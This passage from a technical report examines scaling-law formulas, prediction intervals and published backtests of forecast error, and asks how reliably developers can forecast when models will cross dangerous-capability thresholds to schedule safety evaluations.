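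A break causes a much larger forecast error. In the earlier example, the line predicted a loss of 2.05 at 1,000 units, but the true loss after the break was 1.79. On the invented test, the developer would expect a score of 39 and see 81. The largest run in the developer's fit, with a loss of 2.56, would have scored 25.1, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

A developer whose models all score near chance has no data from which to estimate m or k, and has to borrow them from other models or an easier version of the test. Truong and colleagues note that the sigmoid step is sensitive to the fit's starting values and settings, even when those data exist. It also assumes that models with equal loss get equal scores, an assumption that failed badly for GPT-4o and o3.

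Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and forecast accuracy directly from compute. Their formula for the accuracy Q is

−log(Q) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model gets 10% right at 1 unit of compute and each tenfold increase in compute halves −log(Q). Accuracy then rises from 10% to 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The formula needs only two constants to produce this S-shaped curve, but it always puts the steepest point at 37% accuracy, whatever the test.

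Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that direct forecasts were more accurate than two-step ones, which they attribute to compounding errors. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, a two-step forecast using a sigmoid fit the smaller models better than a direct broken power law did, but predicted the larger models less accurately. However, a developer can't use the direct method until models start to score above chance on a test. Krajewski and colleagues left out every run that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance. When all current models still fail a dangerous-capability test, the loss may be the only measure that changes, and a two-step forecast with a wide margin is then better than no forecast.

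Truong and colleagues propose model ability as a different intermediate quantity. They assign each model an ability and each question a difficulty and a steepness, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does for whole benchmarks, then fit ability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. This still takes two steps, but the developer can estimate the difficulties once, from existing models, and reuse them for a new model or another set of questions that measures the same skill. The linear trend can break just as any other trend can.

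### The broken power law

None of the formulas so far can change slope partway and then settle into a new power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed one that can from astrophysics. With n breaks, it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

where the symbol ∏ᵢ means that the brackets for breaks 1 to n are multiplied together. The quantity that the developer increases, such as compute or the size of the dataset, is x, and y is the loss, error rate or other measure of performance.

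| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The limit that y approaches as x grows without end, like the floor E |
| b | The height of the curve, like A |
| c₀ | The slope of the first straight segment on logarithmic axes |
| dᵢ | The value of x at which break i occurs |
| cᵢ | The change in slope at break i |
| fᵢ | The width of break i, where a small value means a sharp turn |

The first three constants describe an ordinary power law with a floor, and each break adds three more, so a formula with n breaks has 3n + 3 constants.

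Each bracket does nothing well below its break, since x/dᵢ is then tiny and the bracket is nearly 1. Well above the break, the 1 no longer matters and the bracket behaves like (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which adds cᵢ to the slope. In between, with a = 0 and a single break, the slope at any point is

c₀ + c₁ × u / (1 + u), where u = (x/d₁)^(1/f₁)

Half of the change has happened when x equals d₁. The change goes from 10% to 90% complete while x grows by a factor of 81^f₁, which is 9 when f₁ is 0.5 and 1.6 when f₁ is 0.1. The earlier example of a break has c₀ = 0.097, c₁ = 0.058 and an f₁ close to zero.

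A negative c₁ makes the curve flatten. If c₁ is negative enough, y gets worse as x grows. This happens in double descent, where performance falls for a while as a model or dataset grows and then improves again. An ordinary power law can't describe double descent, or a score that improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again on linear axes. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, their formula can fit any smooth curve. A close match to the fitted runs is therefore no evidence that the formula is right, and they judge it by how well it extrapolates.

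### From runs to a fitted curve

A developer must first choose comparable runs for the fit. Bryant and Liu therefore restricted each published dataset to one training recipe, and in one case also to one body of text, which left 35 of 104 runs. In most of their own experiments, they also ignored losses from the middle of a run. Their recipe lowered the learning rate at the end of training, which changed the loss, so a longer run stopped partway wasn't equivalent to a finished run of the same length.

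Very small models often stray from the trend, so *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits its lines to only the five largest of eight model sizes. When the measure is a test score, a developer should also leave out models that score near chance, as Krajewski and colleagues did, because those scores are mostly noise. Each exclusion is reasonable, but it narrows the range of compute that the developer can extrapolate from.

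In the standard procedure, as Mlodozeniec and Frei describe it, researchers take the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, so that a 1% miss counts the same at every size. They then apply a Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a single failed run can't pull the whole curve towards it. A search algorithm minimises the total by adjusting the constants step by step from a starting guess. Because it can get stuck, researchers run it from many starting points (4,500 in the original Chinchilla procedure) and keep the best result.

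*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) lists the search algorithm, the measure of error and the starting points as choices that can each change the fitted curve a great deal. Yet more than half of the papers that *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) examines give incomplete or no information about how they fitted their curves.

Even when a search finds the best-fitting curve, other curves can fit almost as well and give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial set of runs on which two curves both came within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the fitted range, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. On four real datasets, the researchers looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned, and the estimates from these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146.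 Part of that spread came from poor searching, since the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. They propose an algorithm that finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all nearly optimal curves, which gives developers a range instead of a single forecast.

A distance of 300 is much larger than any published safety buffer, and a developer that includes its latest model in the fit only has to extrapolate by the size of the buffer. The warning applies in full to a developer that forecasts a frontier model from a curve fitted to small experimental models.

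With a broken power law, the developer must also choose the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues set aside the few largest runs, fit the formula to the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keep the number that best predicts those largest runs. They use the same test to decide whether to drop early runs from before a sharp break. This is sensible, but the result depends on two or three runs, and a little noise in those can add or remove a break.

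### Prediction intervals, and how few runs there are

Researchers often express uncertainty with the bootstrap. They draw a new dataset from the old one at random, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and do this perhaps 200 times to see how much the forecast varies. Bryant and Liu use the bootstrap to compare formulas but warn against using it for prediction. The bootstrap measures uncertainty in the fitted curve, but not how far a new run may fall from the curve or any error in the curve's shape. With more data, the bootstrap interval keeps shrinking even if the formula is wrong.

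*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) builds 95% intervals for scores on public leaderboards, and nearly all of the observed scores fall inside them. Most of the intervals' width comes from differences between models that the fitted curve doesn't explain, and little comes from uncertainty about the curve's constants. A developer whose intervals are wide for the same reason could add many more runs to the fit without narrowing them much.

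Bryant and Liu instead use conformal prediction, which sets the width of the interval using past forecasting errors. They sort the runs by compute, fit the curve to the smallest 40%, forecast the rest and record the errors. Then they move the cut up by 5% of the runs and repeat, until the cut passes 85%. For a 90% interval, they discard the most extreme 5% of errors on each side and apply the remaining range to the new forecast.

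This method allows for errors in the curve's assumed shape, provided that they resemble earlier ones. It assumes that the next error comes from the same distribution as the recorded errors, which is not true of the first run after a new break. A developer also needs at least 19 recorded errors to cut off 5% on each side, and at least 99 to set a limit that only one run in a hundred will exceed on the dangerous side.

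Few developers have that many comparable models near the frontier. Mlodozeniec and Frei say that researchers often fit scaling curves to only a few dozen runs, most of them small. OpenAI's loss series has only 13 models, and they did not all use the same recipe. A developer that started forecasting after the fifth of 13 such models would have eight forecast errors. Even if the trend had not changed, the next error would have a one-in-nine chance of being worse than all eight. A power law with three breaks has 12 constants, almost as many as there are models.

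A handful of runs is sometimes enough to forecast performance at a larger scale. On several language tasks, Caballero and colleagues fitted results from seven sizes of GPT-3 and correctly forecast the eighth, which was more than ten times larger than the seventh. But these are selected examples of success, and a formula with one break has six constants, so seven runs leave almost no data to check the fit. The researchers list the need for enough data as a limitation, and expect organisations with more compute to forecast better because they can do more runs.

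### A break beyond the largest run

More data and better algorithms don't help when the break lies well beyond the fitted runs. Take a broken power law with a = 0, c₁ = 0.3 and f₁ = 0.5, and suppose that the largest run so far is at one tenth of the break scale. The effect of the break on that run is

(1 + 0.1²)^(−0.15) = 1.01^(−0.15) = 0.9985

so y is 0.15% lower than it would be without the break. At ten times the break scale, the effect is 101^(−0.15) = 0.50, and the break has cut y in half.

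| Scale, as a multiple of the largest run | Scale, as a multiple of the break | Reduction in y due to the break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 1 | 9.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 50% |

The developer would have to notice the 0.15% dip in loss. Repeat runs in the dataset above differ by a median of 0.027, which is about 1% of a loss of 2.56 and seven times the size of the dip. If repeat runs scatter by 1%, the developer would need to train its largest model about 180 times to reduce the uncertainty of the average to half the size of the dip. Even then, it could fit the dip without a break by making c₀ slightly larger.

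A constant is unidentifiable when very different values of it fit the data equally well, as is the case here for c₁, d₁ and f₁. Suppose the trend is instead about to flatten, with c₁ = −0.1. That raises y by 0.05% in the largest run and by 26% at ten times the break scale. The data don't favour halving over a 26% increase, or over no break at all. A fitting program will still return a value for each constant, but that value will depend on noise and on where the search started.

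A sharper break is even harder to detect. With f₁ = 0.1, the break changes y in the largest run by only about three parts in a trillion, but it still halves y at ten times the break scale. A gradual break with f₁ = 1 is easier to detect because it puts the largest run 2.8% below the old trend, which is more than the noise, although a slightly steeper straight line would account for most of that difference.

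In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues tested this limit on a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. As the training set grew, the model's error followed one power law up to about 415 examples and a much steeper one after that. They report that they could extrapolate the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the break scale. They had averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size, which no developer could afford at the frontier. Even when they used noise-free points generated from the fitted formula, they needed points from at least 415 examples, at the break itself.

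If a break is sharp enough, the fit must include runs near or past it, no matter how many times the researcher repeats the smaller runs. If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, no current method can extrapolate past it. Runs from well before a sharp break are often useless for forecasting what comes after it, although they can still help when only one run lies beyond the break.

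A developer setting evaluation intervals therefore can't use a fitted curve as evidence that no break is coming. In the table, this break has moved y by only 2.2% at four times the largest run, which is as far as a fourfold buffer reaches, and the next round adds a run much closer to the break. The greater danger is a sharp break just past the largest run, because even a short extrapolation would then be wrong.

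### Smooth or broken

A smooth formula has few constants, and every run helps to estimate them, so noise in one run has little effect on the fit. Suppose a developer has runs from 1 to 100 units on the invented curve, and noise causes a 1.4% error in the ratio between the first and last losses. Extrapolating to 10,000 units covers the same logarithmic distance again, which adds another 1.4% error to the forecast of 1.64 and keeps it between 1.62 and 1.66.

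Now suppose the developer adds a run at 200 units and uses a broken formula with a sharp break at 100. The new slope depends entirely on the last two runs. These are only one doubling apart, and the forecast is more than five doublings away, so the same 1.4% error in their ratio means the forecast could be anywhere from 1.51 to 1.77. The broken formula makes the forecast almost six times less precise, with no benefit if there was no break, but the smooth formula's narrow range is wrong if there was one.

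Tests on real data don't settle which formula to use. Caballero and colleagues found that their broken power law extrapolated best on most of the vision and language tasks they tried. Krajewski and colleagues found that a simple power law on the logarithm of accuracy did slightly better on average, and Bryant and Liu found that a formula with two breaks did no better than simpler ones. A broken formula is most useful once a developer has several runs past the suspected break. Before that, a smooth formula gives the better central forecast, and the developer has to allow for a break in some other way.

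A developer can average the forecasts from several formulas, giving more weight to formulas that forecast past runs well. This protects against picking a single bad formula, but the developer should keep the separate forecasts as well as their mean. Suppose the developer gives a 90% chance to the smooth forecast of 39 points on the invented test and a 10% chance to a break that would lead to 81. The average is about 43, which neither formula predicts and which hides the one-in-ten chance of a model far above the threshold. If all the formulas in the average are smooth, their forecasts will be similar, which will give the developer false confidence.

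A developer can include breaks in a forecast by placing a prior on them, which is a probability for each possible break before looking at the new data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) does this, using a neural network trained on artificial curves to forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single line. A simple version needs no neural network. If breaks came at random, on average once per hundredfold increase in compute, a fourfold increase would have a 26% chance of containing at least one. The data can't correct the prior for a break well beyond the largest run, so the forecast there depends on how accurately the developer has recorded how often past curves broke and by how much.

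The most cautious approach is to assume that the steepest slope the developer considers plausible begins immediately after the largest run, whether or not the data show a break. If the developer uses the slope after the earlier invented break as its worst case, the forecast at 1,000 units is 1.79 instead of 2.05. This approach suits scheduling evaluations because the developer needs to know the earliest point at which a model might cross a threshold. But no formula gives the steepest possible slope, so the developer has to take it from past breaks, and a future break could be steeper than all of them.

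## Measuring forecast error by backtesting

A developer can backtest a fitted curve on existing models to estimate how wrong its forecasts will be, since the curve alone doesn't show this. If the trend broke in the past, the break shows up in the errors.

### The procedure

The developer sorts its runs by compute and picks a cutoff. It fits the curve to the runs below the cutoff, forecasts every run above it, and records each error with its extrapolation distance. Then it raises the cutoff and repeats. Finally, it plots error against distance and reads off the error at the distance to the model it plans to train next.

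Suppose the invented curve did steepen just after 100 units, and the developer has since trained models with 1,000 and 10,000 units. At each cutoff, the developer fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. The table shows how much each forecast overestimates the loss.

| Largest run in the fit | Forecast at 10 times the compute | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0% | 14% | 31% |
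| 100 units | 14% | 31% | |
| 1,000 units | 14% | | |

At the first cutoff, the tenfold forecast has no error because the break lies beyond it. A developer that stopped there would conclude that tenfold forecasts are always accurate. At the last cutoff, the break is already in the data, but the line is still 14% too high because three of its four runs follow the old slope. The evidence also shrinks quickly with distance, from three forecasts in the table at a distance of 10 to only one at 1,000.

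Every error in the table underestimated how well the models would perform, which is the dangerous direction. Most studies report the size of their errors but not the direction, so a developer should record both when it runs its own backtest.

Studies also summarise errors differently. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Either can be calculated for a loss or a test score, but a 2% error in loss is not comparable to a 2-point error in a test score.

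### Mistakes that make forecasts look too good

In random cross-validation, a researcher hides a random share of the runs and fits the curve to the rest. Most of the hidden runs lie between runs that are still in the fit, so this mainly tests interpolation. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained a grid of 134 language models that varied in size and amount of data, and used the Chinchilla form to forecast the loss of hidden runs. The average error was 0.81% for runs hidden at random inside the grid, but 5.17% for three runs with about ten times the compute of any run in the grid.

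Random hiding can also understate how much better one formula is than another. Videau and colleagues propose adding one exponent to the Chinchilla form, which lets model size and data interact. This reduces the error by a factor of 2.5 inside the grid, to 0.33%, but by a factor of seven for the three largest runs, to 0.70%. The benefit depends on the data, though. On another group's grid, the extra exponent only reduced the error for the largest runs from 2.46% to 2.31%.

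Another mistake is to choose a formula by its error on the hidden models and then treat that error as an estimate of future error. If a researcher tries several formulas on the same hidden models, one will have the lowest error by luck even if all are equally good, and that error will be too low an estimate for future models. Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods on the same hidden models and found errors from 8.2 to 19.7 points. A developer that adopted the best of the six shouldn't count on an error of 8.2 points for its next model. It should choose the method at an early cutoff and measure the error at a later one. This precaution matters most for the broken power law, because the researcher also chooses the number of breaks and may drop early runs.

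Averages over many tasks can hide large misses. In the study by Krajewski and colleagues, the power law missed by an average of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks, but the miss was only 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions on which the models already scored above 90%, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A score close to its ceiling has little room to move, so almost any formula forecasts it well. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Owen, which found that compute predicted average performance across a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones. A dangerous-capability threshold usually depends on one test or a few, so the average error across many tasks is the wrong estimate of forecast error for that threshold.

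Related models can make the evidence look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used eight sizes of one model family and eight checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of each, before a few exclusions. That gives 64 points from only eight training runs. If n checkpoints come in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

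n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.9, the 64 checkpoints are worth about nine. Public leaderboards have the same problem, because many of their entries are fine-tuned versions of a few base models. Bryant and Liu remove part of it by keeping all runs with the same compute on the same side of the cutoff.

### Errors in loss

The cleanest published test comes from particle physics. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained models to classify jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. They fitted the Chinchilla form to 136 small models, each trained with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, before training five larger ones, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at most. Because the forecast came before the larger models were trained, nobody could have chosen the formula to suit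 the result.

Those percentages make the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the loss barely changed. The five large models had losses between 0.7583 and 0.7859, a range of less than 4%, although the largest used 24 times as much compute as the smallest. The fitted law predicted a fall of 0.0240 from the smallest to the largest, but the loss fell by 0.0276, so the forecast missed 13% of the improvement. On a curve this flat, a developer learns more from comparing the forecast change with the actual change than from the percentage error in the loss. The study does show that a smooth trend can continue for two orders of magnitude when the training recipe stays nearly the same. It provides no evidence about language models, whose recipes change often.

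Bryant and Liu compared six formulas on nine sets of runs, five of them from published language-model studies. They hid the roughly 10% of runs that used the most compute and predicted their loss. The table gives the root mean squared error in the logarithm of the loss, so 0.023 means a typical miss of about 2.3%. Each column is one of the five language-model sets, named after the study that produced it.

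| Formula | Chinchilla | Muennighoff | Gadre | Porian | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu's own | 0.008 | 0.060 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.005 |
| Chinchilla form | 0.023 | 0.093 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| Broken power law, two breaks | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Single-input formula without breaks | 0.067 | 0.094 | 0.121 | 0.112 | 0.104 |

The errors of the best and standard formulas differ by a factor of 1.5 to 4, but the choice of dataset matters even more. The same formula has an error of 0.5% on one dataset and 6% on another, so a developer can't use somebody else's runs to estimate its own forecast error.

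The broken power law forecasts poorly here, but probably not because of its breaks. Bryant and Liu gave it a single input, while the two formulas at the top of the table could treat model size and data separately. The formula in the last row also has a single input but no breaks, and its errors are almost identical.

A developer can forecast the loss accurately and still forecast the test score poorly, even though the score is the only result its policy mentions. In the invented multiple-choice test from the previous section, the score rises fastest at a loss of 1.90. At that point, an error of 0.26% in the loss would move the forecast score by about 1 point, an error of 1% by 3.6 points, and an error of 5.17% by about 17 points.

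### How often test scores scale regularly

A direct forecast of a score assumes that the score follows a regular curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They counted a task as regular if its score lay close to a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) passed. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up, which is the pattern that a developer watching for dangerous capabilities fears most.

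Small changes in the set-up can also affect whether scores appear to follow a trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one study and went up and down in the other, and the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible in one study but not in the other, where the models' losses covered too narrow a range to show it.

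The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty of forecasting scores to the number of steps involved. A score depends on several stages of training and on the evaluation itself, so forecasting it involves the difficulties of forecasting loss and others as well. A carefully chosen measure removes some of the irregularity, but not all.

A straight line is a strict standard, and an S-shaped curve might describe some of the tasks that failed it, so the 39% figure is not the share of capabilities that nobody can forecast. Lourie and colleagues limit the finding to current practice and expect that better methods could change it. The finding still means that a developer has to show that its own test scales regularly before trusting a forecast, and that a good record on other tests is weak evidence.

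### Forecasting pass rates and accuracy

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the backtest procedure most clearly. They used the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Their single target was the largest model at the end of its training, which took about 2.16 × 10²² operations. They fitted a curve to all the checkpoints below a compute cap, forecast the target, and repeated this with different caps.

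The models attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from a set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers forecast the pass rate at k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They modeled the negative logarithm of this rate as a power law with a floor, with separate constants for each k.

On GSM8K, the error fell as the cap rose and then levelled off. With 1 or 100 attempts (k), forecasts were useful once the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and the error in the negative logarithm then settled near 10%. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the remaining error was larger.

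The effect of a 10% error depends on the pass rate. If the true rate is 50%, the forecast falls between 47% and 54%. If the true rate is 2%, the forecast falls between 1.4% and 3.0%, so it can be off by nearly half. Dangerous capabilities are likely to start out as rare successes, where the relative error is largest.

In the same experiment, a formula that separated parameters from training tokens fit the existing checkpoints better than one based on compute alone, but it forecast the target no better overall, so a close fit is weak evidence of an accurate forecast. A third formula used the probability that a model gave to a written reference solution. Its constants stayed stable even when the fit included only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecast errors were similar to those of the other two. It also requires the new model's probability as an input,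 so a developer must train the model first or forecast that probability too.

A hundredfold distance is encouraging because it far exceeds the twofold to sixfold steps in published policies. But the result covers one target in one model family, whose models all had the same training data and no later reinforcement learning. The design also overstates how much distance adds to forecast error, because lowering the cap removes runs from the fit as well as moving it further from the target.

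Krajewski and colleagues tested forecasts over a range much closer to a typical evaluation interval. They fitted curves to training runs that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, then forecast accuracy for models that used up to 6.7 times more. Their power law on the logarithm of accuracy had an average error of 2.03 points, compared with 2.54 for a broken power law with one break. Each was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

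| Benchmark | What it tests | Power law, error in points | Broken power law, error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |

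The broken formula had both the smallest and the largest error in the study. When the researchers moved the cutoff, the power law's errors generally stayed low, while the broken formula's varied more. Consistency matters more to a developer than a slightly lower average error, because the developer will use the formula once, at a cutoff it didn't choose.

The same study shows that a developer who judges a forecast by its error on the runs used to fit it can underestimate the error on other runs by about half or more. With a formula that also included model size and amount of data, the average error was 0.9 points on the fitted runs and 1.8 points on the runs held back. For HumanEval with repeated attempts, the error rose from 1.1 to 2.8 points.

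These results fit with the finding that most tasks scale irregularly. Krajewski and colleagues found scores fairly predictable, but they controlled the training recipe, used an S-shaped curve, left out scores near chance and tested popular benchmarks. They also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from models trained with a thousand times less compute, although models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew. A developer can hope for similar accuracy only if it trains all its models in one way and already sees some success on its test.

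### Why the broken power law won in 2022

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which first tested the broken power law, reported the opposite result. The broken power law gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. The best of the four rival formulas was most accurate on 14% and 10%.

The formulas it was first compared with were weaker than the later one, the power law that Krajewski and colleagues used. Three of the earlier formulas can't describe a curve that steepens and then flattens on ordinary axes, as many test scores do. The power law has an S shape built in, so it can fit such scores without a break.

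The two tests also varied different quantities. In the 2022 comparison, the researchers mostly increased the amount of training data for a fixed model, while Krajewski and colleagues increased total compute, so model size and data grew together. Caballero and colleagues report that repeat runs scatter more when model size is on the horizontal axis, and scatter reduces the accuracy of a formula with six constants more than one with two.

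In most of the 2022 study's plots, the fitted runs already cover the region around the break. These plots test whether the formula can extrapolate past a bend in the fitted data, whereas a developer setting an evaluation interval worries about a bend that nobody has observed yet. The paper also includes an accurate extrapolation to more than 100,000 times the fitted scale, but one success at that distance doesn't show how often such forecasts fail.

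Counting the tasks on which each formula forecasts best also hides how large its errors are on the others. On one ImageNet task, the broken power law missed by less than 1% and a plain power law by about 14%. On one task from Caltech101, another image collection, the broken power law missed by about 21% and the plain one by about 13%. For an evaluation schedule, one error that large can matter more than several slightly better forecasts if it underestimates a dangerous capability.

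### Forecasts over time

Companies schedule many evaluations by the calendar, and over a few months both compute and training methods change. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether the best score developers could reach with a given amount of compute stayed the same over time. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a capability boundary, a sigmoid giving the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should fall below. They fitted each boundary to open-weight models from one period and checked it against models from the next. Most periods lasted three months.

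On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of 2 points can still be serious, because if only 96% of models fall below the boundary, twice as many as intended lie above it. The developer's strongest model is the most likely to be among them.

On competition mathematics, the boundary kept rising, so models with the same pretraining compute scored higher in later periods. GPT-4o and o3 showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues checked their boundaries only within the range of compute shared by both periods, so the experiment tests whether a boundary holds over time, but not whether it extrapolates to larger models.

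Pimpale and colleagues tested forecasts on models that were both later and stronger than those the forecasts were based on. They sorted 38 models from a public leaderboard into four groups by release date, then forecast each group after the first from all the earlier ones. They measured error only on models at the frontier.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute, error in points | Starting from release date, error in points |
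|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo ratings from users' votes | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a summary of other benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecast started from the release date, probably because the date also reflects better algorithms. But a forecast based on dates assumes that progress continues at the same rate, so it will be too low if developers speed up.

All the errors are much larger than the 2 points that Krajewski and colleagues found in their controlled experiment. This backtest is closer to the position of an outsider, who has to forecast models from many companies with different recipes. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a root mean squared error of 8.2 points would mean that one forecast in twenty was too low by more than 13 points. The hypothetical company's alert threshold was 20 points below its capability threshold,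 so an error of that size would use up two thirds of the gap. This estimate may be optimistic, since some of the test windows were only two months long and each contained few frontier models.

### Cyber, agent and biology tests

The six benchmarks in that backtest cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues then used the method based on release dates and Elo ratings to forecast results on three tests of AI agents, but did not backtest it on those. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a simple scaffold, and 87% with the best available one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, their 95% interval for matching the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to use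 for setting an evaluation date.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, reports a rare backtest that includes cybersecurity. It addresses tests on which every new model gets nearly full marks. The researchers asked whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how well it will do on hard ones.

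For each half-year, the researchers divided the problems into easy ones, which the three best earlier models had all solved, and hard ones. They gave their forecasting methods only transcripts of correct solutions to the easy problems. In the most accurate method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrated these judgements on models from the previous half-year and then predicted each new model's ability on the hard problems.

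Across four subjects and 16 new models, this method's mean squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model would equal the average earlier one. That baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. For cybersecurity, the method's mean squared error was 0.20, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.45 units of ability. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem with a steepness of 1, a miss of that size would put the forecast at 39% or 61%.

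The method needs transcripts that include the model's written reasoning and its tool use. The error for cybersecurity rose from 0.20 to 0.75 without the reasoning and to 0.79 without the tool use. Companies often hide their models' full reasoning, so an outside evaluator might not be able to use the method.

The method also handled the most important change badly, because judgements calibrated on older models underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. In mathematics and science, where the researchers could go back to 2024, the method failed to beat the no-progress baseline in four of ten tests. In cybersecurity and coding, they could test only two half-years, both after reasoning models had become common, so the good cybersecurity result comes from a period without a comparable change in training methods.

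This forecast also differs from one based on a scaling curve because it requires transcripts from the new model, so evaluators can't make it until the model exists. A company could use it to decide whether a finished model deserves a closer look, but not to determine in advance how much more compute is safe.

Biology has even less data for backtesting. The most relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much more often people succeed at a harmful task when a model helps them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a large uplift study can take months, while new models appear much faster. As an initial step, it proposes a regression that predicts uplift from public benchmark scores. A regression on five benchmarks has at least five coefficients, so evaluators would need more than five comparable uplift studies to begin measuring its errors.

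Public backtests therefore provide very little evidence about forecast error for dangerous capabilities. The transcript study covers a year of cybersecurity results, mostly for open-weight models, and doesn't forecast from compute. None of these studies forecast results on a biological-weapons test, a measure of human uplift or a test of a model's ability to copy itself, and then checked the forecast against later models. A company that uses the published errors to set its own evaluation interval has to assume that performance on dangerous tasks is as predictable as performance on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

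Companies could fill part of the gap themselves by running their current automated cyber and biology tests on all the old models they still have, then applying the same procedure. They would have to put equal effort into getting the best performance from each model. Pimpale and colleagues scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold got 62% from the same model. If only the newer models had the better scaffold, the curve would contain a 29-point jump unrelated to training. Backtesting also can't help where all the old models score at chance.

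### Published errors by study

The first three rows of the table concern loss, and the next five concern scores, pass rates or ability. The last row mixes the two because half of its language tasks measured loss.

| Study | Form | Quantity | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uslu and colleagues | Chinchilla | Loss on particle jets | Up to 113 times | Mean 0.26%, largest 0.66% |
| Videau and colleagues | Chinchilla; the same with an extra exponent | Language-model loss | About 10 times | Mean 5.17%; 0.70% |
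| Bryant and Liu | Chinchilla; their own; two breaks | Loss on the original Chinchilla runs | The 10% of runs with the most compute | Typically 2.3%; 0.8%; 7% |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Power law on log accuracy; one break | Accuracy on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times | Mean 2.0 points; 2.5 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Power law with a floor | Negative log pass rate on school mathematics | Up to about 100 times | About 10% for 1 or 100 attempts |
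| Pimpale and colleagues | Release date, then general capability, then a sigmoid | Frontier scores on six benchmarks | The next group of models, sometimes two months | Typically 8.2 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sigmoid boundary | Score that 98% of models stay below | The next period, usually three months, at the same compute | Coverage within 2 percentage points on four of six benchmarks |
| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | Comparison of transcripts | Ability on hard cybersecurity problems | Half a year | Mean squared error 0.20, in units of ability |
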